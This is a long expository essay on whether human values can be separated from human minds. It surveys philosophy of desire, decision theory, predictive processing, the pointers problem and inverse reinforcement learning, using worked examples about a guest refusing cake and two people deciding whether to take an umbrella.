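# Can human values be separated from human minds?

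## What would it mean to separate values from a mind?

Human values are the things people treat as worth pursuing, protecting or honouring, such as honesty or a friend's welfare. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about how a person's values relate to that person's beliefs, habits of reasoning, body and social life. The disagreement has practical consequences. Economists try to recover what people "really" prefer from choices that look mistaken, and AI researchers try to give machines human values. Both projects assume that one can take values out of a person and use them elsewhere.

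Separating values from a mind is hard because different values and beliefs can lead to the same behavior. A guest at a birthday party might turn down a slice of cake for several reasons. She may dislike cake. She may love it but be trying to keep her blood sugar down. She may have counted eight slices for nine guests and politely left hers for someone else. Or she may be allergic to walnuts and wrongly believe the cake contains them. The host sees the same refusal in every case. A machine that learned to decline cake for her would suit her if she dislikes it. If she was being polite, it would fail her when a second cake arrived. If she was wrong about the walnuts, it would fail her from the start.

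*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this puzzle formally. A simulated agent sets out for a vegetarian café, but passes a donut store and eats there, even though another branch of the store was closer to its starting point. Volunteers asked to explain the path wrote that the agent preferred the branch where it ate, that it did not know about the nearer one, or that it had meant to reach the café and gave in to temptation. In another test, the agent ate donuts on two outings out of three. The researchers' program still gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café, because a taste for donuts could not easily explain the long detour it took to avoid the store on the other outing. Just over half of 50 volunteers (54%) agreed.

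All these explanations use one simple model of behaviour. A person has values, beliefs about the world, and some way of planning that turns the two into action. Decision theorists and machine-learning researchers make the model exact. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, measuring how good it is. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation. The *planner* turns the reward function into the policy, and it includes the agent's biases and limits. Beliefs can be modelled separately, as Evans and colleagues do, or included in the planner.

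A planner can make a large difference to what an agent does. Evans and colleagues gave their agents hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which a reward loses weight steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. If a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full worth, then $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. If both sums are delayed by 30 days, the order flips, though the agent likes money just as much as before. The $110 then counts for about $3.44 and the $100 for about $3.23. An agent that foresees such flips takes the long way round to avoid the donut store, while one that has the same tastes but does not foresee them takes the short way and goes in.

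### Several things called values

The word "value" covers several things, and the guest may have all of them at once. Hunger is a bodily drive. Her wish, just then, for cake over fruit salad is a *preference*, a disposition to choose or rank one option above another. In economics and neuroscience, *subjective value* means a single number for how much an option is worth to a chooser at a given moment. Health and courtesy are values in the broad sense, which hold across many occasions. The last is the judgement she would reach after thinking the matter over, which may agree with any of the others or with none.

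Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, compare two of these. They call broad values "core values" and use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. In a brain-imaging experiment from their own group, participants rated how important behaviours such as correcting injustice were to them, and how much they liked activities such as eating an apple. The liking task activated regions that earlier studies had linked to subjective value, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain. The importance task activated the dorsal striatum and a different prefrontal area, one often active when people think about themselves. Brosch and Sander knew of no other imaging study with that prefrontal result, so it is weak support for a sharp division in the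 brain, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about liking also apply to core values.

Some broad values also don't fit calculations of subjective value. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) studied sacred values, which people typically refuse to trade for material benefits, and asked whether the brain handles them as rules or as costs and benefits. According to the review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, the study found activity in regions that other research links to retrieving rules. This is indirect evidence that the brain handles sacred values as rules, since one region can serve many tasks.

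Broad values conflict as well. *Nudging to donate organs* describes Alice, who wants to donate her organs to save lives but also wants not to because of a religious belief. A list of her values would include both without settling what she wants all things considered. That depends on the trade-off she herself would make, and she may not have made it yet. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* notes that the preferences researchers infer from choices may have existed beforehand, or people may form them while choosing, in which case they are called *constructed preferences*. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that people construct preferences in new situations, where reflection turns their latent values into definite preferences.

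Reflection can't always settle what a person values. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* points out that people sometimes drink to lower their own inhibitions. A rule that ignored everything they decided while drunk would therefore overrule a choice they made sober.

Evidence about one of these things therefore may not apply to another. A brain signal that tracks how much someone would pay for a snack does not show that loyalty has a similar signal. People might also improvise their answers to a survey about snacks without improvising their loyalties.

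### Four kinds of separability

"Separate" is ambiguous too. Values are *separable in description* if one can state them without describing the rest of the mind. They are *separable in mechanism* if an identifiable part of the person carries them, and *separable in identification* if the available data fit only one account of them. They are *separable in transfer* if another system, given an account of them, could use it to identify what the person would care about in new cases.

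Values can be separable in one of these senses but not in another. An economist can describe a shopper as if she ranked every basket of goods and bought the best she could afford. That description may fit her purchases perfectly even if nothing in her head contains a ranking, in which case her values are separable in description but not in mechanism. Evans and colleagues wrote the simulated walker's utility function as a distinct piece of the program, which a programmer could move to another agent. The walker's values are therefore separable in mechanism, but they can't be identified from a single walk to the donut store, because that walk fits several utility functions. More data would help only up to a point, since a mathematical proof shows that even a complete record of behaviour fits many combinations of values and planner.

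Someone can identify a value correctly and still fail to transfer it to a machine. Suppose the host correctly infers that the guest refused the cake out of politeness, and programs a household robot to be polite in the same way, by leaving the last slice to others. In a home where refusing food insults the cook, the guest would eat the cake but the robot would not, because it lacks her sense of what politeness requires in an unfamiliar home. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* describes a more general form of this problem: people value abstract, everyday things rather than arrangements of quantum fields, so a machine with a very different model of the world needs some way to find those things in its own model.

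### What three views of the mind lead one to expect

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example: pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing and a desire to be rid of it. On this view, any state that plays this role is pain, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. A functionalist therefore expects values to survive a change of material.

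Functionalism offers less support for the idea that values could be moved alone. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but may leave it at home if she enjoys getting wet. Because no single mental state determines what a person does, functionalists, following David Lewis, define mental states together, by their relations to one another, to the senses and to behaviour. The guest's concern for her health is therefore defined partly by its relation to her beliefs about sugar. Functionalism allows the whole pattern of states to be moved, but that pattern may be most of a mind.

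Defenders of the *embodied* view hold that thought and feeling depend on the body in ways that a picture of the brain as a computer leaves out. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, distinguish a weak form, in which brain areas for movement and sensation help make up abstract thinking, from a strong form, in which posture, the gut and other things outside the brain do so too. They are writing about cognition in general, but if the strong form holds for valuing, a perfect record of the brain would still lack part of what it is for a person to care about something. Some theorists discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* also argue that the concepts a creature can acquire depend on its body. If they are right, even a list of values may depend on the body, because any such list uses concepts.

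*Enactivism* is the view that mind is the activity by which a living body keeps itself going and makes sense of its surroundings. One strand holds that mental processes are a richer version of the biological processes that maintain any organism, even a bacterium. Its proponents expect to find no component that holds values, because they think things matter to an organism through its whole activity of staying alive. Transferring values to a machine with no life to maintain looks doubtful for the same reason.

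Much of the argument about bodies depends on the difference between a cause and a part. Baking powder is part of a scone, while the oven only makes it rise. Similarly, a fall in blood sugar may make the guest want the cake (causal dependence), or her watering mouth and the pull in her stomach may be part of what wanting the cake *is* (constitutive dependence). This difference determines what a copy must contain. A baker can replace the oven with another source of heat, and someone who moved the guest's wants into another system could replace the blood sugar with any signal that did the same job. But if the watering mouth and the pull in her stomach are part of the want, a system that left them out would not have that want.

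An experiment in which hunger shifts people's choices shows that hunger is a cause of those choices. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa complain that some theorists move from such evidence to the claim that the cause is part of the mental process. They point out that a bowling ball's contact with the alley helps to bring down the pins, but the ball's spinning does not extend into the alley. Defenders reply that they count something as part of the process only if it belongs to a loop in which brain, body and surroundings continuously act on one another. Newen and Gallagher think the dispute will stay unresolved until the two sides agree on the central concepts. Adams and Aizawa's complaint does have force against any argument that shows only influence.

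### Who wants separable values

Economists want to separate people's preferences from their errors because they judge policies by those preferences, and people's actual choices are often inconsistent. *Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) examines a remedy that Bleichrodt, Pinto Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for surveys about states of health. Their method fits people's choices with a model that has a utility function and three further numbers, one for loss aversion (the extra weight people give to losses) and two for the way people distort probabilities. The method then sets the three numbers to 1, which removes both effects. This corrects the planner (how people turn values into choices) and keeps the utility function as the reward function (what they value).

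Sugden doubts that the result is anybody's true preference. Suppose the winner of a competition can choose between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. The gamble appeals more to a winner who sees two possible gains than to one who thinks of the €100 as already won and now at risk. Sugden argues that neither view is the correct one. The axioms of rational choice do not settle the matter either, because many different rankings satisfy them. He finds the method defensible if officials adopt it as their own rule for treating citizens consistently and do not present it as a discovery about citizens' minds. A *normative assumption* is a premise about what counts as a person's values or mistakes that observation alone cannot supply.

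Someone who chooses between a snack and a sum of money must compare them somehow. To explain and predict such choices, many neuroscientists look for a *common currency*, a single scale on which the brain ranks unlike goods. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment in which activity in one prefrontal region followed participants' willingness to pay across money, trinkets and snacks.

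AI researchers hope that a machine can infer human values from what people do or say and then act on them, but they are often vague about what those values are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. They drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, which probably raises the second figure. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives an example of what such training can lose. The people who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the developers then reduced their ratings to one reward signal.

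Debate about giving machines values often starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that human intelligence is deeply entangled with people's goals, values and culture, and that a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own upbringing. But Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and it doesn't explain how anyone could extract a particular person's goals from her. Even if a machine could have any goal, the guest's reasons for refusing the cake might still make sense only together with the rest of her.

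## Are valuing and believing separate states?

The guest who refuses the cake because of walnuts wants to avoid an allergic reaction and wrongly believes the cake would cause one. If the host shows her the recipe, she corrects her belief and takes a slice, but her wish to avoid a reaction doesn't change. If people's reasons could always be divided this clearly into wishes and beliefs, someone could extract their values by collecting only the wishes.

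The classic version of this picture comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs and desires are *distinct existences*, with no necessary connection between them. According to Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, he thought that even in a perfectly rational person, no belief rationally requires a matching desire, or vice versa. His modern followers add that all motivation comes from desire. As the philosopher David Lewis puts the view in *Desire as Belief* (1988), people tend to do what they believe will serve their desires, and without desires they would have no motive for anything. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version, on which reasoning can change a desire only by starting from another desire.

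Philosophers often explain the difference by *direction of fit*. A belief should fit the world, so it is mistaken if it doesn't. A person with a desire tries to make the world fit the desire. For example, a shopping list and a till receipt might both say "milk". If there is no milk in the bag, the receipt is wrong, but the list isn't, because it records what the shopper meant to buy.

Humeans can allow that desires depend on beliefs. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) describes the standard account, in which a person's desire for something that could turn out in several ways is an average of her desires for each way, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The guest has little desire for the cake because she thinks it is likely to contain walnuts. Only her desire for a world with every relevant detail filled in doesn't depend on her beliefs. But almost everything people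 say they want, such as a job or a slice of cake, could turn out in several ways, so how much they want it depends partly on what they believe. Hume's picture therefore cleanly separates only a ranking of whole worlds from belief, and nobody could write down such a ranking.

### States that do both jobs

Some philosophers think that a single state, which they call a *besire*, can have both directions of fit. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* counts defenders of besires as one of two main camps that dispute the Humean theory. Suppose a woman notices that her friend in hospital is lonely. She seems to feel drawn to visit at the same time, without consulting a separate wish to help lonely people. If her concern is a besire, nobody could copy it without also copying how she sees her friend's situation.

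Humeans object that a person can have the belief without the desire. In a deep depression, the woman might still judge that her friend needs a visit but have no desire to go, which suggests that the belief and the desire were always separate states. Defenders of besires can answer that she no longer sees her friend's need in the same way. But they then need evidence of that change besides her staying at home, or no case could count against their view.

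In 1995 the philosopher Ruth Millikan took a different approach, starting from animal signals. She described *pushmi-pullyu representations*, named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call both signals food and summons the chicks, who don't have to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat. Millikan thought such representations were more basic than separate beliefs and desires, because an animal with separate ones also needs a way to combine them. She found them in people too. A parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what the family does and instructing the child.

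The guest may have learned to leave the last slice in this way. Her politeness would then consist of knowing what one does at parties, and that knowledge would move her directly, without a separate wish to be considerate. Millikan accepted that people also have ordinary beliefs and desires, so her account doesn't entirely overturn Hume's picture. But it does mean that we can't assume his picture fits every value, least of all manners and customs, which people learn as descriptions and instructions together.

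### Desires as predictions

A more sweeping challenge comes from neuroscience. *Predictive processing* is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, explain that the brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction, as in perception, or by moving the body to make the prediction come true, as in action. On this account, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry. Some leading proponents conclude that desires and predictions are not essentially different.

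Critics ask why a creature would act when it could change its prediction instead. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) give the example of a starving person who removes the prediction error by no longer expecting to eat. Proponents answer that some predictions resist revision because the brain gives them high *precision*, meaning it treats them as very reliable. The body "expects" a core temperature of about 36.5 to 37.5°C, so someone who is getting cold puts on a coat instead of revising the expectation. Kiverstein and colleagues extend the idea to habits and skills that people acquire over a lifetime, such as drinking coffee in the morning.

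Yon and colleagues reply that precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. A state that represents a hand as already holding a mug, firmly enough to move the arm, can't also track where the hand really is. Yet people do watch their hands and correct a reach midway when something disturbs it. So the brain seems to need, at some level, separate states for where the hand is and where it should go.

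They also cite addiction, in which people can feel compelled to take a drug they expect no pleasure from, and obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases seem to be weaker evidence than the reaching, because a predictive theorist could describe the compulsion as a persistent prediction about one's own actions, alongside a separate prediction about how pleasant those actions will be.

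Other researchers in this tradition still distinguish beliefs from desires. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) assigns them to different parts of the model. Beliefs are probabilities for the hidden states of the world, and desires are probabilities for the observations that the agent prefers. One of the co-authors is the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed much of the theory. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reject the worry that such models leave no room for desires.

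Writing desires as probabilities can't show that a brain lacks desires, because every utility function can be written this way. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) converts utilities to probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each utility, then dividing each result by the total so that they add up to 1. If coffee is worth 2 and no coffee is worth 0, the results before dividing are about 7.39 and 1, so the desire becomes a "prediction" of coffee with probability 0.88. The translated formula still contains two lists of probabilities, one for what the agent thinks will happen if it acts and one for what it prefers. Someone who wanted to copy the agent's values would copy the second list.

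### Is wanting something the same as believing it good?

Another way to reject Hume's separation is to tie desires to beliefs about what is good. If the tie were strict, one could learn what a rational person wants by learning what she thinks is good. Lewis formalized this idea and tried to refute it, first in 1988 and then more simply in 1996.

For any proposition *A*, let *A*° be the proposition that *A* would be good. Let *P* measure how likely a person thinks a proposition is to be true, and *V* how much she desires it to be true, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The *desire-as-belief thesis* says that for every rational person, *V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*°). If *A* is the proposition that the town builds a bridge, a rational resident's desire for the bridge should equal her confidence that it would be good.

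Under Lewis's second premise, *invariance*, learning that the town will build the bridge doesn't change how much she desires it. The thesis must still hold after she learns this, so her desire must then equal *P*(*A*°|*A*), her confidence that the bridge would be good given that the town builds it. Since her desire has not changed, *P*(*A*°|*A*) = *P*(*A*°). So the fact that the town builds the bridge must be no evidence about whether it would be good.

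Ordinary learning can break that equality. Suppose the resident gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four possibilities: the bridge is built and good, built and not good, not built though it would be good, or neither built nor good. Her confidence that it would be good is 1/2, and so is her confidence that it would be good given that it is built. A well-informed friend then tells her that the bridge is built, or would be good, or both. This rules out the last possibility, and standard Bayesian updating gives 1/3 to each of the other three. Her confidence that the bridge would be good rises to 2/3, but her confidence that it would be good given that it is built is still 1/2. She has reasoned well, yet she can no longer satisfy both the thesis and invariance. Lewis kept Bayesian updating and gave up the thesis.

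If the argument works, it rules out one exact equation between desire and belief, but it is not evidence about how brains store either. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2016) points out that the thesis concerns what rationality requires, so a Humean could accept it and still hold that beliefs and desires are different states. Lewis meant his result to cover states that are both beliefs and desires, but it applies only to those whose strength as a desire always equals their strength as a belief.

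Bradley and Stefánsson also think invariance is false. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, *V* measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose that surviving the day is 100 units better for someone than dying, and that news she already has counts as 0. If she thinks the two are equally likely, news of survival scores +50 and news of death −50. If she is 99% sure of surviving, the scores are +1 and −99. News of survival now has a value of almost 0, but she cares about her life as much as before, since the gap between the scores is still 100. This seems a good reason to reject Lewis's premise.

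The simple thesis also has trouble with degrees of goodness. The resident may be certain that a footbridge would be slightly good, and so want it only slightly. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome proposes that rational desire matches *expected* goodness, the average of the possible degrees of goodness weighted by their probabilities. He thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept this. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (2015), Nissan-Rozen proves that even this version holds only in trivial cases, given three further conditions he finds reasonable. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's version is consistent with Jeffrey's theory if the content of claims about value can vary.

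Hájek and Pettit defend a similar escape. They suggest that "good" may work somewhat like "here", so that what it picks out depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. Lewis's proof requires *A*° to stay the same while the resident's probabilities change, and on this view it may not. Lewis had foreseen the move and thought it too easy, because such a proposition would not mean that anything is objectively good. If what the resident means by "good" depends on the rest of her mind, a list of the things she calls good also isn't enough to extract her values.

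Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that *A*° was conditional from the start. Being confident that the bridge would be good means being confident of a good outcome *given* the bridge, so learning that the town will build it doesn't change that confidence. Lewis had earlier proved that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way, but Campbell replies that this would be a different and controversial argument. Another proposed way to save the thesis is to replace Jeffrey's theory with causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about rather than what it is evidence for. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that this may work, but Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, finds that versions of Lewis's argument still arise under most formulations.

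Bradley and List's reply bears most directly on whether values can be separated. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state. The factual state might include how many people would use the bridge, and the evaluative state whether quick journeys matter more than a quiet riverbank. Suppose the resident's probability for each pair is the product of her probabilities for the facts and for the evaluation. Learning facts then never changes her evaluative beliefs, and the desire-as-belief thesis can hold without contradiction. Her values would be beliefs, but they could still be described separately from her factual beliefs. So even if Hume was wrong to treat valuing and believing as different kinds of state, values might be separable in description. That depends on whether a person's evaluative opinions stay the same when her factual ones change.

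Bradley and List imagine someone who is slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump, so he would like jumping to count for more in what makes a good athlete. If he learns that he will sprint well after all, he may want sprinting to count for more instead. People commonly adjust their standards to their prospects, so the multiplication rule probably fails for many real values.

### What choices leave open

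Even if beliefs and desires are separate states, someone who sees only a person's choices may be unable to tell the two apart. Suppose Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella.

| | Chance of rain | Taking it (rain / dry) | Leaving it (rain / dry) | Expected value (take / leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 10 / 5 | 0 / 7 | 6 / 5.6 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 4 / 8 | 0 / 11.2 | 6 / 5.6 |

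Ana and Ben both take an umbrella. Ana thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. For her, taking the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. Ben thinks rain is as likely as not. He minds getting wet less than Ana does, but dislikes carrying an umbrella on a dry day more. For him, taking it is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and leaving it is worth 0.5 × 11.2 = 5.6.

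More choices of this kind would not tell Ana and Ben apart. Ben's chance of rain is 2.5 times Ana's, and each of his utilities in rain is hers divided by 2.5. His chance of dry weather is 0.625 times hers, and each of his utilities in dry weather is hers divided by 0.625. The factors cancel when one multiplies probability by utility. If the same factors relate their utilities for raincoats and taxis, they will make the same choices about those too. They will still choose alike after seeing a dark cloud, provided they agree on how strongly it indicates rain.

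The difference matters when someone moves the utilities into another system. Suppose a machine combines them with its own forecast of a 30% chance of rain. With Ana's utilities, taking the umbrella scores 6.5 and leaving it scores 4.9, but with Ben's the scores are 6.8 and 7.84. A machine using Ben's utilities would therefore send Ana out without the umbrella, even if it had used them to predict every one of her choices correctly.

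The trouble arises because an outcome's worth may depend on the state of the world, here the weather. Leonard Savage's classic theory of decision avoids this by assuming that some outcomes are worth the same in every state. But in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that choices don't reveal which outcomes those are. In a two-state version of their currency example, a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar in the first case and one that pays a dollar in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks they are equally likely. If a yen is worth the same to her in both cases instead, her probabilities must be 0.6 and 0.4, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150.

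Jeffrey's theory also allows the same preferences to fit different combinations of belief and value, as Rosas and colleagues explain. One can redescribe an even chance of a prize worth 1 as a two-thirds chance of a prize worth 1/2, so that the person looks more hopeful about winning and less keen on the prize. The same redescription turns every gamble worth *x* into one worth *x*/(1 + *x*), which rises whenever *x* does, so the ranking of gambles is unchanged. Hájek and Pettit note that if Lewis's equation holds for a person under one description of her mind, it fails under other descriptions that are equally good.

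One can restore a single split between beliefs and values in several ways. One is to stipulate which outcomes have constant worth, as Savage's theory requires. Another is to get the probabilities separately, by asking Ana how likely she thinks rain is or by assuming that she believes what her evidence supports. One can also ask what she *would* choose if the chance of rain were 30%, which would distinguish her from Ben. In Jeffrey's theory, probabilities become unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Asking Ana questions provides a new kind of evidence, which is useful if she answers accurately, but one can't test the assumptions against her choices. All these methods assume that Ana and Ben choose well given their own beliefs and values, which real people often fail to do.

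### Values and the things they are about

Even if someone finds the right split, Ana's utilities still concern things as she conceives of them. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that this makes it hard even to say what another system would have to learn. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy. They may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, or care about strangers they will never meet. These desires concern *latent variables*, which are things in a person's model of the world that she doesn't observe directly. Some of these things may not exist. Someone may want ghosts themselves to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy her.

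If a machine trying to help someone adopts her model of the world, it takes on her mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses a better model, the things she cares about may not appear in it. Asking for her verdict doesn't solve the problem. A machine that shows her pictures of possible worlds might learn to prefer those in which massacres go unreported. If it describes its plans instead, she may be unable to foresee their effects or even understand them, as someone in a premodern society would struggle to judge a plan for genetic engineering. The machine also can't learn from her choices how much she cares about people whom those choices don't affect.

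Wentworth is more hopeful about trees. A tree is a pattern that occurs in many places, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could learn to recognise trees. Values about such things have a fair chance of surviving transfer out of a human mind. How serious the pointers problem is depends on how many of the things people value are like ghosts rather than trees. Friendship and dignity probably fall somewhere in between.

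The problem can also arise within a single agent when it replaces its own model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model includes. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, which would leave the goal undefined. Humans made this switch easily and still wanted warm rooms.

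De Blanc ran a small test of whether an agent can keep its goal when its model of the world changes. A simulated agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program looked for a way to match the new squares with the old ones so that either model could replace the other in predicting what the agent would sense and what its moves would do. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third, and split the new middle square about evenly between those two. Under this translation, the right end keeps its full value of 1 and every other square is worth 0, as one would hope.

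The translation would have preserved some other goals less accurately. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5, though the agent never valued a middle square. The value of the right end carries over exactly because the agent can sense that end in both models. The test is also much easier than any human case, because the two models are almost alike and share the same senses and movements. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

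A review published with *The Pointers Problem* sketches another approach, in which the machine would keep the person's basic picture of the world fixed and consider only new models it could interpret in terms of that picture. Each new state would then have the value of the old state it corresponds to. The reviewer adds that the machine should use the person's prior beliefs as well as her utility function, so that running it would make sense from her point of view. Ana's case supports this, because it takes both her probabilities and her utilities to determine what she does with the umbrella. But a machine that needs both must be given much more than her values.

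Even a perfect match between two models might not determine what a value becomes. Suppose a woman lays a place at dinner for her dead grandmother because she believes the ghost comes to eat, and then she stops believing in ghosts. She might stop laying the place because nobody is coming, or continue in her grandmother's memory and feel that this was the point all along. Either choice is consistent with everything she did while she believed. Which choice is true to her values depends on what else she cares about, and perhaps on a decision she has yet to make.

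## Can values be worked out from behaviour alone?

Unlike Ana and Ben, real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge what they will enjoy. Anyone who wants to learn a person's values from her behaviour must therefore also work out which of her actions were mistakes.

AI researchers call the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. A reward function is easier to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) than for scrambling an egg. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed working backwards from the behaviour of someone who does the task well to the reward she seems to be pursuing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and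 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists had been doing something similar since the 1980s to predict how people would respond to new policies. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24%.

Many of these methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. In the usual version, if one option is worth *g* more than another, the odds of choosing it are *e* to the power *g*. Suppose the guest refuses cake nine times out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, and *e* to the power 2.2 is about 9, so refusing must be worth about 2.2 units more to her than eating. When actions have later consequences, the program guesses a reward function, works out how a noisily rational agent with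 that function would behave, and adjusts the guess until the agent's behaviour matches the person's.

Even a noisily rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Suppose the guest refuses because cake would spoil her dinner. Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it, here about −0.1 for refusing and −2.3 for eating, will always fit her behaviour perfectly. But an agent with these rewards would still refuse cake on days without dinner. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data from a single environment can rule out such alternatives.

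Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. They also describe an experiment that shows why this matters, in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot trained by a method that mixed its goal up with the workings of its old body failed completely, while one whose reward function left those workings out learned to crawl.

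### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

These methods work because they assume that the person is rational apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn from behaviour without that assumption. They model a person as a planner *p* and a reward function *R*, with rewards between −1 and 1. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so *p*(*R*) = policy. The observer must infer *p* and *R* from the policy.

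They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the guest would do at parties that will never take place and what she would say if asked why, since answering a question is also behaviour. More observation can't help, because the observer can already predict everything she would do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had posed much the same puzzle, which he called the *easy goal inference problem*. The task is to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete record of what she would do in any circumstances. It is easy only compared with the real task, where data and computing power are scarce, and Christiano thought it was still unsolved.

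Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem has two parts. The first is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. The second is that for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function leads it to do so. This is true by definition, because producing a policy means turning some reward function into it. The guest's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving cake, hating it, or wanting something unrelated to cake.

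Suppose the guest's life consists of just three situations. Each pair of numbers below gives her reward for taking cake and for refusing it.

| Situation | What she does | Ordinary reading | Zero reward | Reward for doing what she does | The same, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last slice on the plate | Refuses | −0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
| A second cake arrives | Takes | 0.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
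| Third slice, late at night | Takes | −0.6 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |

On the ordinary reading, she is polite, likes cake and would be better off without the late slice. Her planner picks the option with the higher reward, except late at night, when she eats whatever is in front of her.

The other columns show what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. An *indifferent planner* does what the guest does regardless of the rewards, so the rewards can all be zero. A *greedy planner* picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 for whatever the guest actually does and 0 for anything else. An *anti-greedy planner* picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is the greedy planner's with the signs reversed. All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly.

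One can also reverse the signs of the ordinary reading. The guest then dislikes fresh cake, longs to grab the last slice from the other guests, and picks the option she likes less in every case except the late slice.

A machine that acts for her needs the correct reading. If it maximises the ordinary rewards, it refuses the last slice, takes some of the second cake and refuses the late slice, and scores 1.5. The guest scores only 0.7. A machine that maximises a reward for doing what she does also scores 0.7, because it copies her mistake. A machine that maximises the reverse of the ordinary rewards takes the last slice, refuses the second cake and takes the late slice. It scores −1.1 by the ordinary rewards, the worst possible result.

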